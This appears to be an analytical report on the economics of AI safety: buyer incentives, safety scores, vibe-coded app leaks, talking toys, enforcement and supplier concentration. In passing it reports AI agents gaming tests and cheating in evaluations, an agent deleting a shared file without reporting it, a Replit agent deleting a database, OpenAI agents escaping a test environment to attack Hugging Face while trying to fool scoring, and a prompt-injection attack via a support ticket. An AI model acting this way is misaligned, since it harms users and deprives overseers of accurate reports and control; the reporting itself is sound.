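This is roughly what one would expect if firms work hardest on the problems that lose them customers, since misuse often hurts people other than those customers. But the gap in testing is moderate, and there are other possible explanations. One is that misuse is hard to test for, because a developer has to guess what strangers will try.

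Public documents show a wider gap in safety reporting between model makers and other companies. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for safety information about 30 widely used AI agents, nearly all of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. At the end of 2025, the developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents, all made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had a detailed safety report about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

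These figures don't include unpublished work, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly without getting credit here, and only four of the 30 developers sent the researchers substantive comments. Even so, a business choosing between most of these agents couldn't see how much testing anyone had done.

A report on the model can't fully show how an agent will behave, because that also depends on the agent's tools, its instructions and what it can do without asking for approval. A model that safely answers questions about refunds may behave differently when it can issue them. In Tsoy's terms, the model maker's work only partly carries over to the firm's task.

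The chain often includes a third company. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models by filling in templates. HubSpot has had outside testers try to break into the product, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. By default, an agent has to ask a person before it acts, but a business can set one to run in the background without approval. Each business largely chooses the safeguards for its agents, but it can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use their agents.

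Neither study measured whether application firms do more safety work when the model they rent is less safe. A weak rule for application firms is useless if they do, as Tsoy assumes, but could make their products more dangerous if they don't.

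## Do buyers reward safer models?

An application firm can avoid some safety work by renting a safer model. If enough firms did this, model makers would have to compete on safety as they already do on price.

How much buyers will pay for a safer model depends on whom the safety protects. A business that lets an agent work on its files wants one that won't delete them, leak them or falsely report that a job is finished. Those failures cost the business money, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that avoids them.

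A business has much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, such as a model's refusal to help a stranger make a weapon, than for ones that protect the business itself. Safeguards for others can even make the product worse for honest customers. For example, a model may refuse a legitimate chemist's question. A model maker that stores requests to detect misuse also stores its customers' confidential documents. If it delays a release to run more tests, customers wait longer for the better model.

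### The case for a race to the top

Dario Amodei has long argued that AI companies can have a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its competitors feel pressure to copy it. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay by a member of the AI testing company Apollo Research, makes a similar commercial argument, that customers who have experienced AI failures will pay to prevent them. Since late 2024, early versions of failures that researchers had only predicted, such as models that scheme or knowingly game their tests, have begun to appear. Ordinary customers sometimes see such failures too, as when an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a database.

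The essay's argument also requires that what companies learn by fixing today's models works on much more powerful ones. Solutions to common problems, such as leaks of company secrets, must also help with rarer and more dangerous ones, such as a model that schemes against its own maker. The essay acknowledges that if little of this knowledge carries over, turning safety research into a product is a distraction.

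A more reliable model is worth more to the businesses that use it. One reader of the essay calls this commercial benefit a "negative alignment tax", in contrast to the common assumption that making a model behave as intended costs money or reduces performance.

### What a buyer gains from a model that cheats less

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, publishes test results for both kinds of safety. One test measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. It puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

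Two other tests measure how often an attacker gets help with chemical or biological weapons in a single attempt. The table gives the results for three recent models.

| Model | Agent cheated | Chemical safeguards failed | Biological safeguards failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

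Suppose a firm gives an agent 10,000 jobs a month, and fixing the result costs $20 each time the agent cheats. The firm would lose $16,000 a month at Neon's rate of cheating and $1,600 at Astra's. It should be willing to pay up to $1.44 more per job for Astra if the two models are otherwise equally good. The rates on a firm's own work could be very different from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a firm that runs agents all day.

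However, the firm will pay only to avoid cheating it knows about. If it discovers one case in ten, Astra seems to be worth only 14 cents more per job.

Users notice some kinds of bad behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. About 43 percent describe an agent that did more than its user wanted, and 17 percent describe destructive actions. Only 6 percent mention reward hacking, and about 1 percent mention tampering with tests. Nobody verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them into categories. Cheating may be rarer than other misbehaviour, but users are also less likely to notice and report it when it succeeds.

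Published scores could help buyers who can't spot the cheating themselves. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan wants the tracker to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model.

One score isn't enough to judge which model is safer. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a buyer can't be confident that it is much better than Neon. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A firm whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably care more about that test than about cheating.

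Even the makers at the top of the cheating table have had models try to cheat in other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its evaluations of what models can do, according to its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. They included GPT-5.4, which is older than the models in the table.

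### What outsiders gain from better safeguards

An honest customer saves no money by choosing a model whose safeguards against chemical weapons fail 1.4 percent of the time (Astra) instead of 5.7 percent (Neon), but the difference could be important for everyone else. If each attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 12 attempts on Neon, or 49 on Astra. With Astra, the model maker would therefore have about four times as many chances to notice the attempts and close the account. But an attacker can also learn from failed attempts, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

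Astra did best on all three tests in the table and Neon did worst, so the two kinds of safety can go together. The same training may improve both, or OpenAI may have worked on misuse because it feared lawsuits, regulation or the harm itself. Three models from two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the scores alone don't show that customer demand caused any of the improvement.

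### Do sales follow safety?

Asking firms whether they want safe AI is of limited use, because few would say no. Their behavior before buying a model is more informative, and most of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed didn't report studying its risks first.

The evidence from sales is also unclear. At Rippling, OpenAI overtook Anthropic as the main supplier of coding models during 2026, and OpenAI's latest models now have the lowest cheating rates. This is consistent with buyers rewarding safety, but OpenAI had also undercut Anthropic on price, and new models often improve in several ways at once. Gray Swan published its scores only in December, so they can't have influenced the switch. At most, Rippling's engineers might have noticed differences in their own work.

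Other buyers put cost or control first. Cursor built its Composer model on an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi, and InternetUA reports that Moonshot's open-weight model was among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test. But Cursor trained Kimi further, so the result may not apply to the model Cursor's customers use.

An incident in July 2026 offers a rough test of whether customers punish a model maker for harming someone else. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring system. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

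OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much business. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in that same quarter. OpenAI might have done even better without the attack, and we can't tell from one incident how customers usually react. Many customers may also never have connected a failed test inside OpenAI with the product they were buying.

### Fable 5 and the customers' data

Record-keeping for Claude Fable 5 is an example of a safeguard that can drive away a model maker's customers. A company that keeps records of requests can look for misuse that no single request would reveal. For example, a question about a chemical and another about ventilation may each look harmless, but a long series of such questions from the same account may suggest misuse.

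For a law firm or a hospital, the same records are a risk. The firm may have promised its clients that no outside company would keep their documents, and a hacker could steal any stored copy. The firm bears these risks, while most of the benefit from catching a criminal goes to other people. It can instead rent an open-weight model from a host that keeps no customer data.

Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to Fable's "data retention issues", which the company discusses in its prospectus. He also cites customers' dislike of several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull. Anthropic had also cut prices, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June may have made some buyers wary. Nobody has measured how much of the slowdown came from data retention, but each percentage point of growth that quarter was worth about $115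 million, so even a small effect would have been expensive.

Restricted answers create a similar problem. Anthropic sells Mythos, which has different safeguards from Fable, only to customers in trusted programs. A small security firm outside those programs has to work within Fable's limits or use another supplier, even if it would never misuse the answers. Admitting more trustworthy customers would reduce this problem, but Anthropic would have to pay to check them.

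### The Pentagon dispute

The U.S. government broke with Anthropic because the company wouldn't drop limits that protect people other than the customer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused on February 26.

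President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), the designation put a $200 million contract at risk, and the government normally reserves such designations for foreign adversaries.

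Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. It won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin pointed out that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

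A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, with the majority finding "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

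The direct cost to Anthropic looks small, since the contract was worth about 0.6 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The indirect cost could be larger. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

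Yet Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, just after the designation, so other customers clearly didn't leave in large numbers. Some may even have preferred a supplier that had refused the Pentagon, but the timing is only weak evidence of that because many other factors drove demand for Claude.

The dispute is also an unusual test of the market. Most customers who dislike a supplier's terms go elsewhere, but the Pentagon also stopped its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could still use Claude for other work. Model makers can learn more from the dispute about how dangerous it can be to refuse a very powerful customer than about what ordinary businesses will pay for.

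### Can safety itself be a business?

Some companies sell safety separately from the model. *The case for AGI safety products* names Gray Swan, Goodfire (tools for understanding what happens inside models), Irregular (AI and computer security) and the AI Underwriting Company (standards and insurance). The essay's author works at Apollo Research, which is building tools that monitor programming agents, and so has an interest in the market's success.

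That market could be large. According to the essay, computer security is about 5 to 10 percent of the size of the IT market. If businesses spent the same proportion on making AI safe, Anthropic's customers alone would spend roughly $3 billion to $7 billion a year, based on its third-quarter sales. The essay accepts that the share could be much lower if making models behave turns out to be easy, or much higher if safety becomes the main obstacle to using them.

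Monitoring has the best chance of protecting both buyers and outsiders. A bank might buy a tool that stops its AI agents from leaking account details, and the same tool might catch an agent attacking another company's computers. Restricting which files an employee can open also limits the damage from a model that pursues its own goals. The essay favours monitoring for this reason, but says nobody has yet shown that the business works in practice.

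No bank will buy protection against a weapon that a stranger builds with the same model. Model makers might, but there are few of them, and the essay warns that they may be too small a market for a growing safety company. A company that sells safety tests may also find that model makers pay more for tests of what a model can do, or for practice tasks that make the model more capable. The essay calls this "getting pulled sideways".

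The essay's answer is that people who care about extreme risks should run these companies. This may help, but founders under financial pressure can persuade themselves that putting profitable work first will pay for more safety work later. One reader of the essay recommends a similar plan, building whatever sells and then returning to safety with more money and staff, but this would work only if the company still wanted to return.

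A firm that publishes safety scores has a further conflict of interest if the companies it scores are also its customers. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, which is better than letting developers pay for their own scores. Gray Swan would still lose money if an unhappy developer took its private testing elsewhere.

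Even a safety tool that works can increase total harm if it leads firms to use agents more. Suppose an agent causes two accidents that hurt outsiders in every 1,000 jobs, and a firm gives it 10,000 jobs a month. A monitor halves the accident rate, so the firm trusts the agent with 30,000 jobs a month. Accidents then rise from 20 to 30 a month.

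## What harm do these businesses cause to outsiders, and who stops it?

Most of the documented harm from products built on AI models takes familiar forms, such as leaked personal data, unsuitable conversations with children, and fraud. In the best-known cases, a security company or a consumer group found the problem, rather than the application firm or the model maker.

### A social network with an open database

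Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in late January 2026. Its founder said, "I didn't write a single line of code". This is called vibe coding. A person describes the software in plain language, an agent writes it, and nobody reads the code closely.

Wiz, the security company that reported the fault, says in *Hacking Moltbook* that its researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes could read and change the entire database. Moltbook kept its data in a database hosted by Supabase. In this kind of app, the visitor's browser connects directly to the database, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. This is safe only if the database has rules about which records each visitor may see, and Moltbook's had none.

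The key gave access to the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, tens of thousands of email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of these conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could have used at the owners' expense.

Wiz reported the fault to Moltbook, which closed the last hole about three hours later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it, although a thief using the public key would have been hard to tell from any other visitor. The founder got a famous product, while the risk fell on users, who couldn't have known about the missing rules when they signed up.

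Wiz's researcher told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same simple fault in many other vibe-coded apps. Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, later searched for exposed data in apps made with Lovable, which builds software from plain-language descriptions (Cornelißen 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). Among 34,545 projects that used Supabase, the researchers found 24,664 pages that sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in, and 7,403 of those pages included email addresses. One business had exposed 280,000 emails it had sent to its customers, most of whom had probably never heard of Lovable.

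Not all of these were leaks, because some of the addresses were test data or public contact details. The sample also wasn't representative, and Crissy Field sells security checks. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes a wider search by the Israeli company Red Access, which found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, a little over 1 percent, contained sensitive corporate data.

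*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined fewer apps more closely. The researchers collected open-source projects in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code, and chose 200 at random from the web apps that were live. Four AI audits of each app produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers removed duplicates, had an agent try harmless attacks, and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 1,186 flaws, about six per app. Ninety-one percent of the apps had at least one flaw, and two-thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. One app, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

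Software written by people has flaws too, so the 91 percent figure doesn't prove that AI writes worse code. But without AI, many of the makers probably couldn't have written their apps or paid someone else to. The people whose data these apps leak would then often have had no app at all, rather than a safer one.

### How often does AI write secure code?

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 186 tasks built from features that human programmers had once written with a security flaw and later repaired. The agents had to write each feature from a description that didn't mention security. The best performer, Claude 4 Sonnet running in the tool SWE-agent, produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but only 11.8 percent of its solutions both worked and were secure.

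Newer models write working code more reliably, but their code still has many security flaws. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) made 450 tasks from 150 real flaws. For each flaw, an agent had to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and used attacks to check whether the flaw had returned. The six agents wrote working code for 74 to 91 percent of the tasks.

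Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional.

| Model | Working and secure | With the extra sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | not tested |

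The sentence costs nothing to add, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working programs fell by only 1.5 points, so a founder who leaves it out probably just hasn't thought of it. A company like Lovable could add such a sentence to every request, which would remove some of the harm without changing anyone's incentives. But more than half of the code was still insecure or broken, and somebody has to pay for the review needed to find those flaws.

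The agents did best on flaws that careful programmers avoid by habit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They did worst when security depended on how people would use the program. On tasks about withholding private information, one attempt in 144 produced a program that worked and was secure. A model can't identify private data without a description of who will use the program, and a founder who has never run a website may not think to provide one.

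More testing doesn't make code more secure if the tests check only whether features work. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote code to import uploaded files and tested it 33 ways. The code passed all 14 hidden checks on whether it worked, but it failed to withstand any of the four attacks because it used a standard file reader that lets a specially written upload do more than it should. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same reader.

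On 48 other tasks, Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that both worked and was secure 86.7 percent of the time, according to *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). Asking for security raised this only to 87.9 percent, because the code became safer but worked less often. The gap between 25 and 87 percent probably comes mostly from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard-to-repair flaws in large projects. Many of these researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model was used to help write the test and was also tested on it, although it came only third.

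We can therefore infer little about a simple booking page from the 25 percent figure. But Deng and colleagues found flaws in ordinary live apps, so the problem isn't confined to hard cases.

### The teddy bear that talked about matches

In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of four talking toys. The Singapore company FoloToy made one of them, Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's technology. Kumma told the testers how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

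OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out. It told Fox Business that its rules protect minors and apply to every developer using its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). The timing suggests that OpenAI acted because of PIRG's report rather than its own monitoring. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its toys while it carried out a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

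The bear soon returned at the same price. AFP found that FoloToy's website now named a different supplier, Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG tested Kumma again in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension, the audit and the bad publicity together seem to have made the bear safer.

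FoloToy profited from the bear, and OpenAI earned whatever FoloToy paid for the model. PIRG's testers were adults, so the tests show a danger to children but not that any child was harmed. Parents buy the toys and care about the danger, so toy makers have a commercial reason to prevent it, but only if someone tells the parents.

A year later PIRG tested seven toys and found similar problems in two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. The $120 panda gave "a detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives at home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short test before launch could easily miss the problem. Even after the problems with Kumma, some toy makers evidently weren't testing for this.

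### Agents that go too far, and people who mean harm

Clear cases of an application firm's agent harming strangers are harder to find. The Replit agent that deleted a database harmed a customer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was running its own test.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how such a case could happen, using a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A developer asks the programming tool Cursor to list a firm's latest support tickets. Cursor's agent does this through a connection that bypasses the database's rules about who may see what. One ticket comes from an attacker and contains instructions meant for the agent. If the agent follows them, it can put private records where the attacker can read them.

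Willison explains that the attack requires access to private data, exposure to a stranger's instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak but makes the agent less useful. The firm benefits from a more useful agent, but much of the loss from a leak would fall on the customers whose records the firm holds.

With fraud, the builder intends the harm. Dor Zvi, the head of Red Access, found many sites on Lovable's domain that impersonated companies such as Bank of America, FedEx and McDonald's, according to index.vn's summary of a Wired report. The number of victims is unclear. A fraudster who can build a convincing copy in minutes needs to trick very few people to recover the expense, so cheaper software can make more frauds profitable. Lovable may earn a subscription fee from the fraudster, although a reputation for hosting fake banks would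 drive away honest customers.

Netlify didn't respond to Wired's questions about the exposed apps in Zvi's findings. The other three companies complained that Red Access hadn't given them enough data or time to respond, but they didn't deny that the apps were public.

### How model makers police their customers

Model makers set terms of use that every customer has to accept. Anthropic can block or change a model's answer when a request breaks its rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). It can also warn customers, suspend them or close their accounts. On services covered by EU platform rules, Anthropic finds violations through its own detection systems and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

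In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back with a new email address. Anthropic restricts access to the riskiest abilities in advance, for example by selling Mythos only through trusted programs.

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. The table uses Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its January 2026 and August 2025 editions, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

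| Period | Accounts banned |
| --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The eightfold jump in 2026 could mean more abuse, better detection or more users. The figures also don't show how many application firms Anthropic banned, because a company's account counts the same as a teenager's free account. Grounds for a ban include being under 18 and opening an account from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve.

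Anthropic also bans some users by mistake. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 users appealed and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of appeals, up from about 4 percent in the second half of 2024. It may be banning more innocent people, or it may have become more willing to admit errors.

Detection is easiest when the model maker knows exactly what to look for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse cases. About 84 percent came from comparing uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. No such list of fingerprints exists for fake shops or for toys' conversations with children.

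### What the model maker can't see

The requests an application sends show the model maker only part of the product. The instructions FoloToy sent with each request may have shown that the model was speaking as a teddy bear, but not what was promised on the box or whether a parent was in the room. A request to build a bank's login page may come from a fraudster or from the bank's own web designer. The model maker could learn more from longer records, but keeping them can drive away honest customers, as may have happened with Fable 5.

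Insecure apps are even harder for a model maker to police. Moltbook's founder wasn't misusing a model, so rules against misuse wouldn't have helped. The fault was in a database run by another company, and the model maker may never have seen the finished site.

Companies in the middle of the chain can see more. When a customer publishes an app, Lovable automatically runs a quick scan for problems such as missing access rules. But the customer has to start the more thorough scan, and Lovable's documentation makes customers responsible for ensuring that their apps are secure enough. When asked about Crissy Field's findings, Lovable called them an industry-wide problem, according to Cornelißen.

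Supabase has tightened the default settings for new projects, but existing tables keep their old permissions. Axios reports that some app-building tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. A private default would protect users who know nothing about security, but it would also add a step for anyone who wants to show an app to friends, who may be the tool's next customers.

### When is a ban worth it to the model maker?

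Suppose a toy maker has sold 10,000 talking bears, and each uses $1 of tokens a month. The toy maker pays the model maker $120,000 a year. If the model maker's margin is 85 percent, as SemiAnalysis estimated for Anthropic, it keeps $102,000 after the cost of running the model. Suppose also that keeping this customer carries a 5 percent chance each year of a scandal that would cost the model maker $10 million in lost business. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, more than the toy maker brings in, so the model maker should ban the toy maker.

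If the customer instead paid $1 billion a year, the model maker would have to give up $850 million to avoid the same $500,000. It would be much better off sending engineers to help fix the product, which may also be better for the public if the repair works. But harm to children counts in both calculations only through the chance of a scandal. A model maker that cares only about money will therefore act faster against harm that makes headlines than against harm that nobody traces back to it.

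OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to act against FoloToy. Futurism points out that OpenAI was entering a major partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toy makers, and the bear from FoloToy, a small customer, could have damaged that much larger business.

Still, money and press coverage can't explain all enforcement. Most of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans never made the news, and the company held to its terms in its dispute with the Pentagon. Successful enforcement attracts less attention than the failures newspapers report, so well-known cases make monitoring look worse than it is.

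### Where a banned customer can go

A ban prevents less harm if the banned firm can easily switch to another supplier. Suppose a firm's product would cause $100,000 of harm a year, and the firm can replace the model it uses within two weeks with another that is just as risky. The ban then prevents only about $4,000 of harm. It prevents more if the new supplier is stricter, or if the threat of losing two weeks' sales persuades the firm to fix the product first. Kumma was safer when it came back, even though its maker had changed suppliers.

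A firm can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can see its requests or close its account. If the firm uses a hosting company, that company can refuse to serve it, but another may accept. Bans and restricted access therefore work best for abilities that only a few closed models have. Restricting a new ability can give defenders some months to prepare before open-weight models catch up, even if it can't keep the ability from determined attackers permanently.

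Shops can stop selling a toy whichever AI model it uses. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to pull two of the toys PIRG tested in 2026, and that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from January 1. Consumer advocates want other states to ban the toys as well, according to *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* (Common Dreams, 2026). Fake bank websites and web apps that leak data don't go through shops, so stopping them depends mostly on whoever hosts them.

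## What happens when many businesses rely on the same few models?

An application firm can test its product carefully and still have it fail because the model behind it fails. If its competitors rent the same model, their products fail at the same time, so customers can't switch to them.

### Why there are few suppliers

Training a model costs the same however many businesses use it. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that this favours large suppliers, which can spread the cost over more sales. One model can also check code, plan holidays and answer health questions, so a single training run serves many industries.

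Suppose a competitive model costs $2 billion to train and 15 cents per dollar of sales to run. A model maker needs about $2.35 billion of sales to break even. If customers spend $10 billion in total, the market can support four equal companies. If spending and training costs both triple, it can still support four. If spending grows tenfold while training costs triple, it can support 14.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, so demand has recently grown faster than that spending. But as the market grows, model makers can spend more on training to beat one another, which leaves less room for newcomers.

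A newcomer also needs chips, and most model makers train their models on data-centre graphics chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for these chips in early 2024. In an earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), they expected scarce computing to produce two markets, one with a few companies at the frontier and another with many competing behind it.

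Yet they also found strong competition. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 companies had built models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and people who compared answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Sales have shifted too. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including those Microsoft sold, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Google had 7 percent. Anthropic's revenue that year was about 1.4 percent of an estimated $3 billion market. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion.

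Prices suggest that competition at the frontier has weakened. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, but SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimate of Anthropic's margin is 85 percent.

Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), they may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. A firm that can use a model as good as last year's best therefore has many suppliers, while one that needs the newest model has only a few. Korinek and Vipra predicted two markets similar to these.

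### Twenty firms and one supplier

Suppose 20 firms translate urgent documents for hospitals. Each handles 1,000 documents a day and could manage 100 more. On any given day, each firm has a 1 percent chance that its model fails and the firm fails as a result. The table compares 20 separate models, which fail independently, with one model that all the firms share.

| | 20 separate models | One shared model |
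| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of firms failing per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10^40 | 1% |
| Documents left untranslated per year | about 1,650 | 73,000 |

The 20 firms have 73 bad days a year between them, whether they use separate models or share one. With separate models, the bad days rarely coincide, so when one firm fails, the other 19 can cover its 1,000 documents because together they can take on up to 1,900 extra. If the firms share a model, they all fail on the same days and none can take on another's work.

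So a shared model can be more reliable than separate models and still do more harm. It could fail only about once every 12 years, instead of once every 100 days, if it were to leave as few documents untranslated as the separate models do.

A single firm gains little by choosing a different supplier. Suppose one of the 20 switches to a separate model that also fails on 1 percent of days. The firm has as many bad days as before, but it can now work on nearly all the days when the other 19 are down. On each of those days, it translates 100 of its competitors' documents in addition to its own 1,000.

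Over a year the firm gains about 360 documents, or 0.1 percent of its work, while hospitals get almost 4,000 more translated. Unless it can charge much more on those days, the firm will stay with the shared model if the alternative is even slightly worse or more expensive. Most of the harm from that decision falls on the other firms' customers.

### When a model goes down

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but all three rarely go down at once. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for about 34 minutes, and a second period of errors followed. Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Claude's outage affected the API as well as Anthropic's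 own products, so it could also have affected application firms' customers.

Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason, although different companies make them. SpaceX, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre is in Memphis, and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all of its capacity.

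Anthropic, however, gave only "an infrastructure issue" as the cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that public information didn't confirm a common cause, and OpenAI's routing error seems like a separate problem. Still, a firm that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have had trouble with both that morning.

Using several models from one company gives even weaker protection. On November 23, errors affected Anthropic's Fable, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Mythos models together for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026*. A firm whose software switched from Opus to Sonnet when Opus failed would have been no better off.

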